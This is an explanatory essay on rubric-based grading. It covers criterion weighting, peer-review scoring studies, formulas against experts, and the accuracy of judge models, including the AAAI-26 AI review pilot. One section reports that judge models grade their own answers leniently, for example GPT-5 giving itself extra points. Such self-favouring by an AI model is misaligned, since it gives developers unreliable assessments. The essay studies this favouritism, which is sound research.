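| Explanation of concepts | 20% | 25% |
| Relevance and range of literature | 15% | 27% |
| Citation in the text | 5% | 8% |
| Use of scientific language | 0% | 6% |
| Sentence and paragraph structure | 0% | 3% |

The lecturers expected critical thinking, which covers the first two criteria, to rise from 50% of the mark in the second year to 60% in the third. Its fitted share was 32% in the second year and 31% in the third. Students who followed the department's stated priorities may have worked on the wrong things.

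However, the fitted percentages don't show exactly how much weight the markers gave each criterion. Several criteria correlated with each other at above 0.7, so it is hard to tell which of them influenced the markers. A criterion can also look unimportant because the essays hardly differed on it. If nearly all third-year students argued competently, argument would explain little of the variation in marks, even if the markers valued it highly.

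Fitted weights also reproduce markers' habits, including bad ones. The department later adopted a formula based on the weights found in the marks, which reassured markers that their standards would not change. It could instead have asked markers to reward critical thinking more. The data can reveal a gap between stated standards and actual marking, but the department has to decide which to change.

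### Equal weights

Developers who don't want to choose weights usually weight every criterion equally. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) describes this as typical of existing rubric-based judges and objects that it treats every score as equally reliable, although a judge model can check a length limit much more reliably than it can assess tone. Giving less weight to unreliable scores is reasonable, but it shifts the verdict towards criteria that are easy to check. If tone matters a lot to the reviewer, the developer may do better to improve that criterion or have a person judge it.

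Equal weights don't give criteria equal influence. Suppose a judge model passes 95% of the answers that satisfy one criterion and 5% of those that don't, a 90-percentage-point difference. On a vaguer criterion, it passes 70% and 40%, a 30-point difference. If the two criteria have equal weights, truly satisfying the first raises an answer's expected score three times as much as satisfying the second.

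Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call this difference the reward gain. They tried to equalise it by rescaling the scores, using the correct answers for each criterion, which a developer normally wouldn't have. This made the rankings worse. With one judge model and dataset, the share of groups of answers ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. The rescaling divides scores on a vague criterion by a small number, which also magnifies their errors. The researchers got better results by limiting how much any one criterion could contribute to the difference between two answers.

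In many applications, the choice of weights makes little difference on average. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and each judge's scores fixed and changed only how they were combined. No method was consistently better, and one alternative weighting gained just 0.27 percentage points of accuracy with one of the judges. HUMAINE suggests this is because one system often dominates, as happened in 78% of its comparisons, where any positive weights would have given the same winner. A rubric writer with little time should therefore work on the criteria first, then on the trade-offs in cases where a wrong verdict would have serious consequences.

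### Asking reviewers to choose between conflicting works

Reviewers who can't assign a number to a criterion can still choose between two works. If the student who asked about the campus prefers answer B, her weight t must be below 0.25. Each such choice rules out some weightings, and a program can then check whether all the remaining ones produce the same ranking of a new pair.

Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 of MultiPref's raters, using up to four choices each person had made earlier when criteria conflicted. For two raters, no fixed weights could explain all their choices. The method settled 110 more comparisons than Pareto dominance, an increase of 2.3 percentage points. Of the 106 additional comparisons with a clear overall preference, it got 16 wrong (15%), compared with an error rate of 0.7% for Pareto dominance.

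Allowing up to eight choices per person settled only 98 more comparisons, and the number of raters whose choices no weights could explain rose to four. Those raters may have been careless, or their trade-offs may have depended on the question. For example, a person might sensibly care more about harmlessness in an answer about medicines than in one about holiday plans. Asking for choices is a good way to find such cases, but a handful of choices doesn't give reliable weights.

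### How peer reviewers turn scores into recommendations

Academic conferences have the same problem on a large scale. Reviewers score papers on several criteria and then give an overall recommendation, but one reviewer may care mostly about novelty and another about experiments. Researchers call this commensuration bias, and it means a paper's acceptance can depend on which reviewers it gets.

In 2013, the organisers of the AI conference AAAI tried to standardise how reviewers combined criteria into a verdict. They wanted to accept "exciting but imperfect" papers, so they told reviewers to strongly accept any paper with a 5 or 6 out of 6 on at least one of eight criteria and a 1 on none. Many reviewers ignored the instructions. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018) point out in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* that a dull paper could qualify under this rule by being clearly written.

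Noothigattu and colleagues proposed learning the rule from reviews instead. They assume only that when one paper scores at least as high as another on every criterion, a reviewer never gives it a lower recommendation. Among all functions that satisfy this, not just weighted sums, they choose the one with the smallest total absolute difference from the reviewers' actual recommendations.

They applied the method to 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers submitted to another AI conference, IJCAI, in 2017. Reviewers had scored originality, relevance, significance, writing and technical quality from 1 to 10. On average, the learned function was within about half a point of a reviewer's recommendation. The researchers then used it to recalculate every recommendation and selected as many papers as the conference had accepted from the set. The two selections overlapped by 79.2%, so about 135 of the 649 accepted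 papers would have been replaced. This doesn't show which selection was better, and the conference may also have considered things that the scores didn't cover.

Recommendations rose roughly linearly with technical quality and significance, as they would under a weighted sum. Writing and relevance hardly mattered unless they were very bad or excellent. A single weight for writing would therefore overstate the difference between a 5 and a 7 and understate how much unreadable writing hurts a paper.

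Noothigattu and colleagues chose absolute differences because, within the family of methods they considered, only this one met three requirements. If all reviewers agree on a paper, the function should give the same recommendation. A paper with better recommendations should not rank below one with worse recommendations. And no reviewer should be able to pull the result towards her own view by misreporting it.

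However, their proof assumes that all reviewers give a paper the same criterion scores and disagree only about how to combine them. Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022), in *No Agreement Without Loss*, show that without this assumption, a reviewer can gain a lot from a tiny misreport. They also object that even under the assumption, the method reduces to taking a median, which ignores some clear differences. For example, recommendations of 8, 8, 3 and 8 give the same result as 8, 8, 9 and 8.

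These objections are stronger against replacing reviewers' recommendations than against using the method to check them. According to Barceló and colleagues, the organisers of AAAI 2022 used the method to identify reviews with significant commensuration bias. An editor could ask the reviewer in such a case to explain her recommendation, since she may have noticed something the criteria missed.

The method has also worked outside paper reviewing. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) fitted a single function to people's evaluations of reviews, and the function predicted new overall scores with an average error of 0.46 points. Separate functions for different types of evaluator did no better.

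### What a weighted sum can't express

Some reasonable standards can't be expressed as a set of weights. Suppose a reviewer scores papers from 0 to 1 for originality and soundness. One paper is original but unsound (1, 0), another is sound but unoriginal (0, 1), and a third is moderately good on both (0.5, 0.5). She prefers the third because she thinks a paper that completely lacks either quality has no value. Under any weights, the third paper's total is the average of the other two totals, so it can't be higher than both.

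Let originality have weight w and soundness 1 − w. The papers then score:

- original but unsound: w
- sound but unoriginal: 1 − w
- balanced: 0.5w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5

The first two scores add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. The balanced paper can tie with both if the weights are equal, but it can never beat both. Fitting the weights to more of her verdicts won't help. (Sadler's works that are more than the sum of their parts present a similar difficulty, but there the missing merit may not appear in the criterion scores at all.)

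Other combination rules can express her preference. If a paper's score is the lower of its two criterion scores, the balanced paper gets 0.5 and the others get 0. If the two scores are multiplied, the balanced paper gets 0.25 and the others still get 0. Under both rules, one low criterion score greatly lowers the overall score, so a single mistake by the judge model can give a good paper a bad result.

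A veto is a milder way to stop strengths from making up for a serious fault. In the seasons rubric, the pupil with the false claim about Earth's distance from the Sun scored 0.83, but her teacher gave her 5 out of 10. If a false claim limited the score to 0.5, her rubric score would match his mark, however well she did on the other criteria. *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for sports and health coaching, has judge models assess safety criteria separately and lets the result override the ordinary score. It recommends reporting how often this happens, which is sensible because an average score would hide it.

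Developers should check that a veto applies to the whole verdict. In *OG-Rank* (2025), a system for training a model to rank options, a judge model scores each option from −3 to 3 on five rubrics, including one for safety. If an option fails a veto check, that rubric's score drops to −3, but the program still adds it to the other four in a weighted sum. With equal weights, an option with a catastrophic safety failure and perfect scores elsewhere would get (4×3 − 3)/5 = 1.8 out of 3. This may be suitable for training, where a graded penalty can be useful, but it wouldn't keep an unsafe option from ranking above a mediocre safe one.

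An order of priority is stricter still, because the most important criterion decides and the next one matters only in a tie. With three yes/no criteria, weights of 4, 2 and 1 have the same effect, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. The seasons rubric's weights of 3, 2 and 1 don't, since an answer that passes only the first criterion ties with one that passes only the other two. Even weights of 4, 2 and 1 don't guarantee the order of priority when scores are finely graded, because a lead of 0.1 on the first criterion adds only 0.4 to the total, and a large lead on the second can outweigh it.

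### When formulas beat experts

Research in psychology makes a strong case for formulas in spite of these limits. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well experts and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as whether patients would recover or prisoners would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well in all but one study.

In 1970, Lewis Goldberg found that formulas imitating clinicians were, on average, slightly more accurate than the clinicians themselves. He had the judgements of 29 clinicians who had read the personality-test profiles of 861 patients and decided whether each was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to predict her judgements. On average, the clinicians' judgements had a correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, and the formulas' predictions had one of 0.31. Each formula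 was fitted only to the clinician's own judgements, but it applied her usual weights every time, without her lapses.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes showed that the weights don't have to be chosen carefully. The table gives some of the correlations he collected between predictions and outcomes. For the last column, he put the measures on a common scale and added them with equal weights.

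| Outcome | Human judges | Formula imitating the judges | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

The last row is the most relevant to reviewing, because the outcome was itself an overall judgement that other people made later. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the human judges, who were the admissions committee. Only students they admitted received faculty ratings, so applicants they had rated poorly were missing, which lowers the correlation for the committee's ratings.

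Later reviews confirmed the general result. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 studies in health and human behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The formulas were clearly better in nearly half the studies, the experts were clearly better in eight, and the rest were close. In 2013, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues looked at hiring and university admissions. Predictions of job performance correlated at 0.44 with actual performance when a formula combined the information, and at 0.28 when experts did.

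This evidence depends on two conditions. The first is an outcome that shows which prediction was right. A patient's diagnosis or an employee's performance can do this, at least roughly, but an essay has no later outcome to show what mark it deserved. Research papers have citations and attempts at replication, but these measure only part of a paper's quality and come years later. Without an outcome, researchers can show that a formula is more consistent than a reviewer, but not that it is more accurate.

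The second condition is a good choice of cues, the pieces of information that go into the formula. Dawes thought that experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. His formulas also worked best with cues for which more is always better, or always worse. A rubric from experienced reviewers can satisfy much of this condition, and Dawes's argument supports having a program add up the scores rather than a judge model. But somebody has to judge whether an argument is convincing before a formula can use it, whereas test scores and past grades are already numbers.

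Even good cues can leave out a rare fact that should change the verdict. Meehl's example was a man who goes to the cinema every week but will obviously stay home tonight because he has a broken leg, which the formula doesn't include. In the invented study of the reading app, the missing fact was that the app's maker had also written the test. Meehl doubted that experts could be trusted to recognise such exceptions, since they tend to see too many. A reasonable compromise is to let a reviewer overrule the formula if she writes down the fact that justifies doing so, and to check later whether other reviewers agree.

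A developer could also test Goldberg's result on reviewing without knowing any essay's true mark. The developer would fit a formula that predicts one reviewer's overall marks from her criterion scores, then check whether the formula or the reviewer comes closer to the average mark that several other reviewers give new essays. If the formula comes closer, it has probably removed some of her inconsistency, though it would not remove a prejudice that all the reviewers share.

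## Having a model apply the rubric

A judge model can misapply a sound criterion. On clearly worded yes/no criteria for research reports, the best judge models of 2026 are about as accurate as trained human annotators. They are less accurate on very long transcripts, and many score their own output leniently. A developer can prevent some of these errors by changing the procedure, but choosing a better model usually helps more.

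### Choices in the procedure

If the judge model sees the whole rubric at once, its verdict on one criterion may influence its verdict on the next, which psychologists call a halo effect in people. To avoid this, Rao and Callison-Burch had Autorubric send each criterion separately, with an instruction not to let the overall quality of the work affect the verdict. With twelve criteria and three judge models, each essay requires 36 requests.

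Asking the model to cite the passage it relied on makes the verdict easier to check, but it can improve the verdict only if the citation comes first. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so it can't draw on an explanation it hasn't written yet. Autorubric's prompt puts the verdict before the explanation. A developer who wants the evidence to inform the verdict can reverse the order or use a model that reasons before it answers.

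When a criterion has several levels, some models favour a level because of its place in the list. Autorubric shuffles the levels and attaches each score to a level's label rather than its position. A model that tends to pick the first option will still make mistakes, but those mistakes won't all shift the score in the same direction.

A model that can answer "cannot assess" doesn't have to guess, but the developer has to decide how to score those answers. Suppose a pupil's answer about the seasons passes the first two criteria, worth 3 and 2 points, but the rest of the page is illegible, so the model can't tell whether she passes the third, worth 1 point for making no false claims. Skipping the third criterion gives her 5/5, or 1. Counting it as failed gives her 5/6, or 0.83, and half credit gives her 5.5/6, or 0.92. Autorubric skips such criteria by default, which is fair to a pupil whose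 page the scanner damaged but could reward an answer for being unreadable.

Several judge models can vote. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). In practice judges share some mistakes, so the gain is smaller.

### What these safeguards added

Rao and Callison-Burch tested several of these choices on CHARM-100, a set of 100 chatbot conversations with six criteria each. With shuffling, three graded examples per criterion and permission to abstain, Gemini 3 Flash chose exactly the right level 60.4% of the time, compared with 57.3% when they removed most of the safeguards. The figures were 51.0% and 48.3% for GPT-5.4 nano, and 19.4% and 19.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Changing the judge model affected accuracy far more than changing the procedure. The researchers ran each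 version only once, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

A panel of all three models scored 57.1%, worse than Gemini alone, because two weak judges can outvote a good one. Panels make more sense when the members are similarly accurate.

Gemini's average kappa with the reference verdicts was 0.68, and a second annotator's was 0.69 on a smaller sample. A language model had written both the conversations and the reference verdicts, so these similar scores are weak evidence of how well Gemini's verdicts would agree with people's.

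The researchers' other test used 819 verdicts by human graders on students' answers to college chemistry questions. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the graders 78.0% of the time without examples and 80.7% with five graded examples per criterion. A much smaller model that other researchers had trained on graded answers to the same questions reached 86.8%. An exam board with thousands of marked scripts might do better to train its own judge than to keep adjusting a prompt.

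Average scores can hide many errors in how a model applies a rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded three AI research systems on 65 questions and ranked the systems in the same order overall, but their rankings matched on only 15 individual questions. Random rankings would match on about 11, since three systems can be ranked in six orders. A developer comparing systems can tolerate these errors because many of them cancel out over 65 questions, but a student graded on one essay has no other scores to offset a mistake.

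### Judge models beside human annotators

Benchmark developers often check their judge models against people. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) cite two benchmarks whose rubric scores correlate well with human judgements: HealthBench and PaperBench, which tests whether AI systems can replicate AI research. They also ran newer judges on HealthBench's own test for judge models, and five models from different families all scored above 0.6. They describe these scores as within the range of solid performance that HealthBench's developers reported.

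Such a score is easier to interpret beside a human one. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 yes/no checks. About two-thirds of the checks are on research reports by AI systems, with an average length of 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words). The rest are on transcripts of AI agents working on software, which record every message, command and result and average 49,400 tokens.

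Two groups of people labelled every check independently. The groups agreed on 90.4% of the checks (kappa = 0.81), and the researchers settled the disagreements by going back to the evidence.

Peng and colleagues scored the judge models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of satisfied criteria that the judge passes and the share of unsatisfied criteria that it fails. As with kappa, a judge gets no credit for passing everything. A judge that passed every criterion would score only 50%, even on the coding transcripts, where the agents satisfied 83% of the criteria.

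| Grader | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, average of both groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The comparison probably favors the annotators, because the final labels came from their own labels. When the hired annotators and the researchers' internal group made the same mistake, it counted as correct. The two groups also differed a lot on the transcripts, where the hired annotators scored 94.8 and the internal group 86.2. GPT-5.4 scored between them.

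However, the benchmark is easier than much real reviewing, because Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were subjective, ambiguous or impossible to decide from the material. A judge that scores 94.7 here may do much worse on a criterion like "the conclusion is not earned by the evidence". Even on the remaining criteria, most models were better at judging a report's format than its reasoning or facts.

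### The mistakes judge models make

Peng and colleagues examined leading models' wrong verdicts and found two main kinds of mistake. Judges sometimes accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion, or added requirements that it did not contain, such as particular wording. With the seasons rubric, a judge making the second mistake might fail a pupil who explains day length but not the angle of sunlight, although the criterion asks for only one of the two.

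In one example, which the researchers condensed from a real case, a coding assistant has hidden instructions not to reveal passwords and not to mention that rule. When a user asks for a secret key, the assistant refuses and cites the rule as its reason. The criterion is whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its instructions. The judge model instead assesses whether the assistant behaved safely, and passes it because it kept the key secret.

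The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped on average by only 16% on the reports and 21% on the transcripts, so a panel of the three might correct many of them. GPT-5.4 was too strict on the transcripts, where it often treated optional steps as compulsory, but too permissive on the reports. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that is strict on one kind of work will be strict on another.

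Telling the judge to be strict doesn't reliably help either. On a fifth of the benchmark, Peng and colleagues added an instruction to pass a criterion only if the work met it explicitly and completely. Qwen3.5-27B gained 11.8 points on the coding transcripts, but Kimi K2.6 lost 9.2. The researchers conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt, but Kimi's large loss doesn't fit that pattern well, because it was the strongest of the six models they tried.

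Asking the same model several times and taking the majority verdict helped a little on the reports and more on the transcripts. Most of the gain came within three to five votes. Voting removes mistakes that the model makes only some of the time, but it doesn't help when the model always misreads a criterion.

### One criterion per request or all at once

RuVerBench supports putting criteria in separate requests when transcripts are long. Once a request contained four or five criteria, every model that Peng and colleagues tested lost accuracy on the coding transcripts, often by 10 points or more. On the research reports, accuracy changed only slightly, sometimes rising and sometimes falling.

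Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) recommend the opposite as a default in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They compared grading methods on school essays, biology answers, an AI agent's attempts to order DNA, and chatbots' responses to harmful requests, all of which people had already graded. The simplest method, giving the judge model the original rubric and asking for one score, usually had the lowest average error or close to it.

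For the biology answers, experts wrote a list of 1 to 22 items for each question, so the researchers could also ask the model about one item at a time and add up the results. The table gives the average error as a share of the scale, so lower is better.

| Judge model | Whole rubric at once | One item at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
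| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |

The smaller models did better with one item at a time, and the two larger ones did slightly worse. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be chance, though the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku is large.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Dev and colleagues measured errors in the total score, where a wrongly passed item can offset a wrongly failed one, while Peng and colleagues measured each verdict separately. One request may be enough for a teacher who needs only a mark, but telling a pupil which criteria he failed requires every verdict to be right. The RAND study also used older models, all released by early 2025, and most of its material was much shorter than a coding transcript.

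Another of its methods did clearly worse. For the essays and the harmful requests, a language model first split the rubric into smaller criteria, and the researchers then fitted weights to examples written by a model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the error on harmful requests rose from 0.098 to 0.235. This isn't strong evidence against separate requests, because a model had rewritten the experts' rubric before the judge applied it.

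Dev and colleagues also compared their best judge, GPT-4.1, with people who weren't experts. Three administrative assistants graded essays, and three research assistants with little biology training graded the biology answers. GPT-4.1's error was about 3 percentage points lower than theirs on the essays. On the biology answers, its advantage was not statistically significant in the most cautious analysis. The model was also more than a thousand times cheaper. These results are useful to a developer choosing between a judge model and untrained graders, but six people are too few to show how well untrained graders do in general.

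### Following the rubric or following taste

A judge model's ratings could agree with reviewers' even if the rubric had little effect on them. The model might simply give high ratings to the kind of writing it was trained on, which reviewers often prefer too. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by giving models from 2023 and 2024 increasingly detailed instructions. The simplest only asked for a rating of quality from 1 to 5. Others added the name of a criterion, such as "logicality", and the most detailed also defined the criterion and described every score. The researchers then correlated the models' ratings with people's on eight datasets.

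They also included perplexity, a measure that used no instructions. A text's perplexity is low when the model would have predicted most of the words, so it shows roughly how closely the text resembles the model's training data.

Naming the criterion raised the correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's ratings and people's from 0.414 to 0.468, and adding the full rubric raised it only to 0.469. The small models Llama 3 8B and Mistral gained more from the full rubric, about 0.05 each, but Phi-3 got worse. On criteria about the quality of the text itself, perplexity correlated better with people's ratings than the models' own ratings did (0.51 against 0.44).

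Detail in the rubric helped most with stories and step-by-step reasoning. On one collection of stories, the average correlation rose from 0.273 when the model saw only the criterion's name to 0.340 when it saw the full rubric. On reasoning problems it rose from 0.349 to 0.392, and on news summaries it hardly changed. Most models have probably learned what people mean by a fluent summary, but they may need an explanation of what counts as "missing a step" in a solution.

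These results don't show that GPT-4 Turbo ignored the rubric, because the definition of coherence would change nothing if the model already judged coherence that way. To test whether a model follows a rubric, a researcher needs criteria that conflict with how the model would otherwise judge, or that contain information it doesn't have.

Newer models can use criteria of the second kind. Most judges in *RubricBench* did so, reaching about 85% accuracy with the experts' rubrics. Those rubrics were specific to each request, while the ones in the 2024 study mostly described general qualities.

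There is less evidence on criteria that go against a model's biases. One criterion in CHARM-100 was whether a response was too short, too long or about right. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 70% of the responses that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. We would expect this if a bias towards long answers had overridden the explicit criterion on length, but the result comes from one model on one synthetic dataset.

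### Leniency towards its own work

Developers often use a model as a judge of its own answers. Pombal and colleagues tested whether yes/no criteria prevent favouritism when this happens. Looking only at criteria that an answer had failed, they counted how often the judge wrongly passed it. They divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism, and 2 means that the judge wrongly passes its own failures twice as often as unrelated models' failures.

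They used criteria that a program can check, so that they would know the right verdicts for certain. On simple instructions, such as writing without commas, nearly all of the 12 judges had ratios a little above 1, but most were too close to 1 to rule out chance. On programming problems, where the judge had to decide whether code would pass particular tests, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5.

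The figure for GPT-5 needs careful interpretation because the model was right about 97% of the tests, so it made few mistakes. It was also a better programmer than most of the other models, so its bugs were probably subtler and harder to notice. When the researchers compared programs that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio fell but mostly stayed between 7 and 15.

Some of this may be repeated error rather than favouritism. A model that misunderstands a problem when it writes the code may misunderstand it in the same way when it checks the code. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* offers some support for this. In that study, eight models from 2026 answered 620 questions from doctors, and each then scored all eight answers on five criteria and ranked them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Telling the judges which model had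 written each answer made the effect slightly smaller, so it probably doesn't depend on judges seeing their own names. However, Pombal and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own writing also favour it more.

The effect in the medical study was present with and without a rubric. But the judges did not have to follow their criterion scores when they ranked the answers, so the 1.22 places don't measure how much a rubric score would change. Pombal and colleagues estimated the change in rubric scores on HealthBench. Compared with how it scored other models, GPT-5 gave itself 4 to 5 extra points out of 100, enough to change the order of closely matched models. Some judges, including the two Llama models, showed no favouritism on HealthBench. The researchers had no physicians' verdicts, so they compared each judge with the majority vote of five judge models, which could make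 the same mistakes.

Judges showed more favouritism on criteria that penalise a fault than on those that reward a merit, and more on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy. Sending one criterion at a time made favouritism slightly worse, possibly because a narrow question is easier to explain away. Using a panel of judges from five families reduced favouritism but didn't eliminate it. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different family than the model that wrote the work, though this is harder when a developer is ranking all the models than when she is grading one.

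### Telling an application error from a bad criterion

When a judge model's verdict looks wrong, the developer has to find out whether the problem is in the model or the criterion. She can have two experts independently apply the same criterion to the same work, using the same material the model had.

| The two experts | The judge model | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agrees with them | None |
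| Agree | Differs from them | The model misapplied the criterion |
| Differ | Either verdict | The wording is unclear |

Suppose a pupil writes "the tilt gives us more light in summer", and the criterion is "explains how the tilt changes sunlight or day length". If two teachers fail her and the model passes her, the model has probably misapplied the criterion. If the teachers disagree, the criterion is unclear about how much explanation is enough, and a better model won't fix that.

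One case proves little, so the developer should repeat this with, say, 100 answers, including borderline ones. If the teachers agree on 90 and the model differs from them on 12 of those, she can try separate requests, a graded example or another model. If the teachers agree on only 65, she should rewrite the criterion before working on the model. She should also ask the teachers to discuss their disagreements briefly. If one says "I missed that sentence", the disagreement was a slip and the wording may be fine.

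Two experts can also agree because they share a convention that nobody wrote down. Rao and Callison-Burch's chemistry data seem to include an example. One criterion gives two points for correctly explaining how potential energy relates to ionisation energy, and another gives one point for a partial explanation. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human graders on the partial criterion in only 16% of cases, far less often than if it had guessed. The researchers report that it gave credit for partial explanations where the graders did not. The graders may have reserved that point for students who had not earned the other two, whereas a literal reader could say that a complete explanation includes a partial one. If so, two chemistry teachers would agree with each other and anyone using the test would blame the model, but the remedy would be to add "but not a complete one" to the criterion. Asking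 a competent person from outside the department to apply the criterion would expose this kind of gap.

Both experts may also be wrong, especially about long works. When the model cites a passage to support its verdict, the developer should show the experts that passage before she counts the disagreement against the model. One of the two groups that labelled RuVerBench scored only 86.2 on the coding transcripts, some of which ran to 180 turns, so a person could plausibly miss the line that determines the correct verdict.

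## Testing a rubric against reviewers' overall judgement

A rubric can produce verdicts that reviewers would reject, even when its criteria are clear and the judge model is accurate. To check for this, a developer has to compare the rubric's verdicts with the reviewers' verdicts on the same works. Most of the recent evidence comes from peer review of research, where AI critics find many real faults and can rate papers roughly as an extra expert would, but are worse at judging which faults matter most. However, few of these studies tested a verdict calculated from a rubric.

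### The procedure

1. Collect overall verdicts from at least two reviewers per work, who judge separately and haven't seen the rubric.
2. Measure how well the reviewers agree with each other.
3. Apply the rubric to the same works, and measure how well its verdicts agree with the reviewers'.
4. Read the works on which they disagree.

The works used to test a rubric should be new to whoever wrote it, and should include good and bad work in about the same proportions as in actual use.

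Reviewers who see a rubric before giving their overall judgement may start to judge by it, which would make the rubric look better than it is. An AI critic's report can influence them in the same way. The organisers of the planned Alignment journal, which will publish research on making AI systems do what people intend, expect to show reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own, so that it doesn't sway them.

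### One hundred papers

Suppose reviewers and a rubric each judge the same 100 papers. The numbers are invented.

| | Rubric accepts | Rubric rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Reviewers reject | 12 | 58 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The rubric and the reviewers agree on 18 + 58 = 76 papers, so raw agreement is 76%. If the rubric had picked its 30 papers at random, the expected agreement would be 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.43. A rubric that rejected every paper would agree with the reviewers on 70% of them, but its kappa would be 0.

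With only 100 papers, this kappa has a margin of error of about ±0.2. A developer will need many more papers to tell whether a new version of the rubric is slightly better.

Whether 0.43 is good enough depends partly on how the editor uses the rubric. If she lets it reject papers by itself, she loses 12 of the 30 papers that reviewers would have accepted. If she only uses it to decide which papers to read first, it helps a lot, because reviewers would accept 60% of the papers it picks out, compared with 30% of papers chosen at random.

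How closely a rubric should match reviewers also depends on how well the reviewers agree with each other. The AI conference NeurIPS tested this in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*: the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. These figures imply an acceptance rate of about 25% and a kappa of about 0.33. By that standard, the invented rubric matches its reviewers at least as well as a second committee would. But if the reviewers were examiners who agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.8, the same rubric would be a poor substitute for one of them.

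### Reading the disagreements

Kappa doesn't tell the developer what to fix. For that she has to read the 24 papers on which the rubric and the reviewers differed. The study of the reading app, whose maker had also written the test, is the kind of paper she would find among the 12 that only the rubric accepted. The study of the contaminated drips could be among the 12 that only the reviewers accepted. (Sadler's two tests of whether a list of criteria is sufficient look for much the same works.)

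She can first give each of the 24 papers to another reviewer, without saying which verdict came from the rubric. If he agrees with the rubric, the original reviewers may have made a mistake. If he agrees with the original reviewers, she asks a person to score the paper on each criterion and has the program recalculate the verdict. If the new verdict matches the reviewers' verdict, the judge model probably misapplied the criteria. If the verdict stays the same, she checks whether any criterion covers the reviewers' main reason. If one does, it probably needs more weight or a veto. Otherwise, the rubric is missing a criterion.

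Suppose that, of 24 disagreements, the extra reviewer agrees with the rubric on 7, hand scoring corrects 6, the weights explain 4, and the other 7 involve papers with a merit or fault that no criterion covered. A better judge model would then correct about a quarter of the disagreements. The developer would gain more by revising the rubric's weights and criteria, which account for 11.

She should also read some of the papers everyone agreed on, since the rubric may have rejected a bad paper for the wrong reason. After revising the rubric, she needs to test it on new papers. If she trains a model against the rubric, she needs another test, because trained models can win on a rubric and still lose in overall comparisons.

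### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI's 2026 conference was the first to give an AI review to every paper in full review. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report that a system built on GPT-5 reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for less than a dollar per paper. The system examined each paper in five stages: story (the problem, the contribution and whether the evidence supports them), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. Each stage had its own instructions, and in some the model could run code or search for related work. The system then combined its findings into a draft, criticised the draft and revised it.

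The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and they did not replace any human reviewers. Authors and committee members who answered a survey rated individual reviews from −2 to 2. The survey received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones.

AI reviews received higher ratings on six of nine measures of quality. Their largest leads were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). But respondents thought AI reviews put too much emphasis on minor issues (a difference of 0.38), made more technical errors of their own (0.22) and gave slightly more bad suggestions (0.11). In 320 written comments, the most common complaint about the pilot was that the AI reviews were weak at judging a paper's novelty, significance and impact.

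The overall ratings may make the AI reviews look better than they are, because authors gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of those of AI reviews. If authors are harsher about all reviews, perhaps because the reviews criticise their own work, that alone would lower the average for human reviews more than the average for AI reviews. The preference for AI reviews was weaker among committee members than among authors. Respondents also knew which reviews were by AI, and they chose whether to take part. Their responses covered at most 9% of the AI reviews.

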